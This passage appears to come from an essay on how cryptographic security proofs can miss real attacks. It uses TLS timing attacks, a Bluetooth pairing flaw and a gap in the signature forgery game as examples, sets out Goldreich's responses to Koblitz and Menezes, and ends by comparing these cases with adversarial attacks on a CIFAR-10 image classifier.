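| 2006 | TLS 1.1 removes most of the difference in timing between the two kinds of error. |
| 2011 | A new proof covers TLS 1.1, on the condition that attackers can't tell the errors apart. |
| 2013 | An attack measures the small difference in timing that remains. |
| 2018 | TLS 1.3 requires a different method of encryption. |

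Bluetooth pairing is an even simpler example. The two devices exchange points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate, and the owner checks that both screens show the same six-digit number. A 2009 security proof assumed that this number depended on the whole points, but in the real protocol it depended only on the *x* coordinates. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an intruder could replace both *y* coordinates with 0 without changing the number. In a quarter of cases, both devices then agreed on the key 0, which the intruder knew.

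Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest's forgery game also has a gap, because it doesn't rule out Bob creating a new key pair under which Alice's existing signature passes the check. That hardly mattered when people thought of digital signatures as replacements for handwritten ones, but in an online lottery Bob could claim Alice's winning ticket.

Goldreich replied to the first of these critiques after it appeared online in 2006. The blog post *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007) lists further responses from him and from Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Hugo Krawczyk. Goldreich blames such failures on inadequate definitions, not on the use of proofs. For example, some texts required only that an attacker be unable to find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted can be correctly proved to meet this requirement, even though it protects nothing. He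 also argues that intuition is especially unreliable in cryptography, because the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will look for whatever the designer didn't expect.

Goldreich concludes that designers can justify assumptions only about an attacker's computing power, not about its strategy. Side channels show that limiting computing power isn't enough, since an attacker can time a system's operations with hardly any computation. A definition must also specify what the attacker can observe, and a mathematical proof can't establish that it has included everything. Goldreich's strongest practical claim is that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, but he gives no figures.

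The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force designers to be precise, and that proofs rule out some attacks, so testers can concentrate on the others. They also note that a failed attempt at a proof can point to a weakness. Both sides would say that the mathematics of the 2001 proof was correct but its model of the protocol was incomplete.

The attackers of TLS and Bluetooth had to exploit something the proofs left out, but an attacker of the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard can win a quarter of the time while obeying every rule of the game, including the limit of 8/255.
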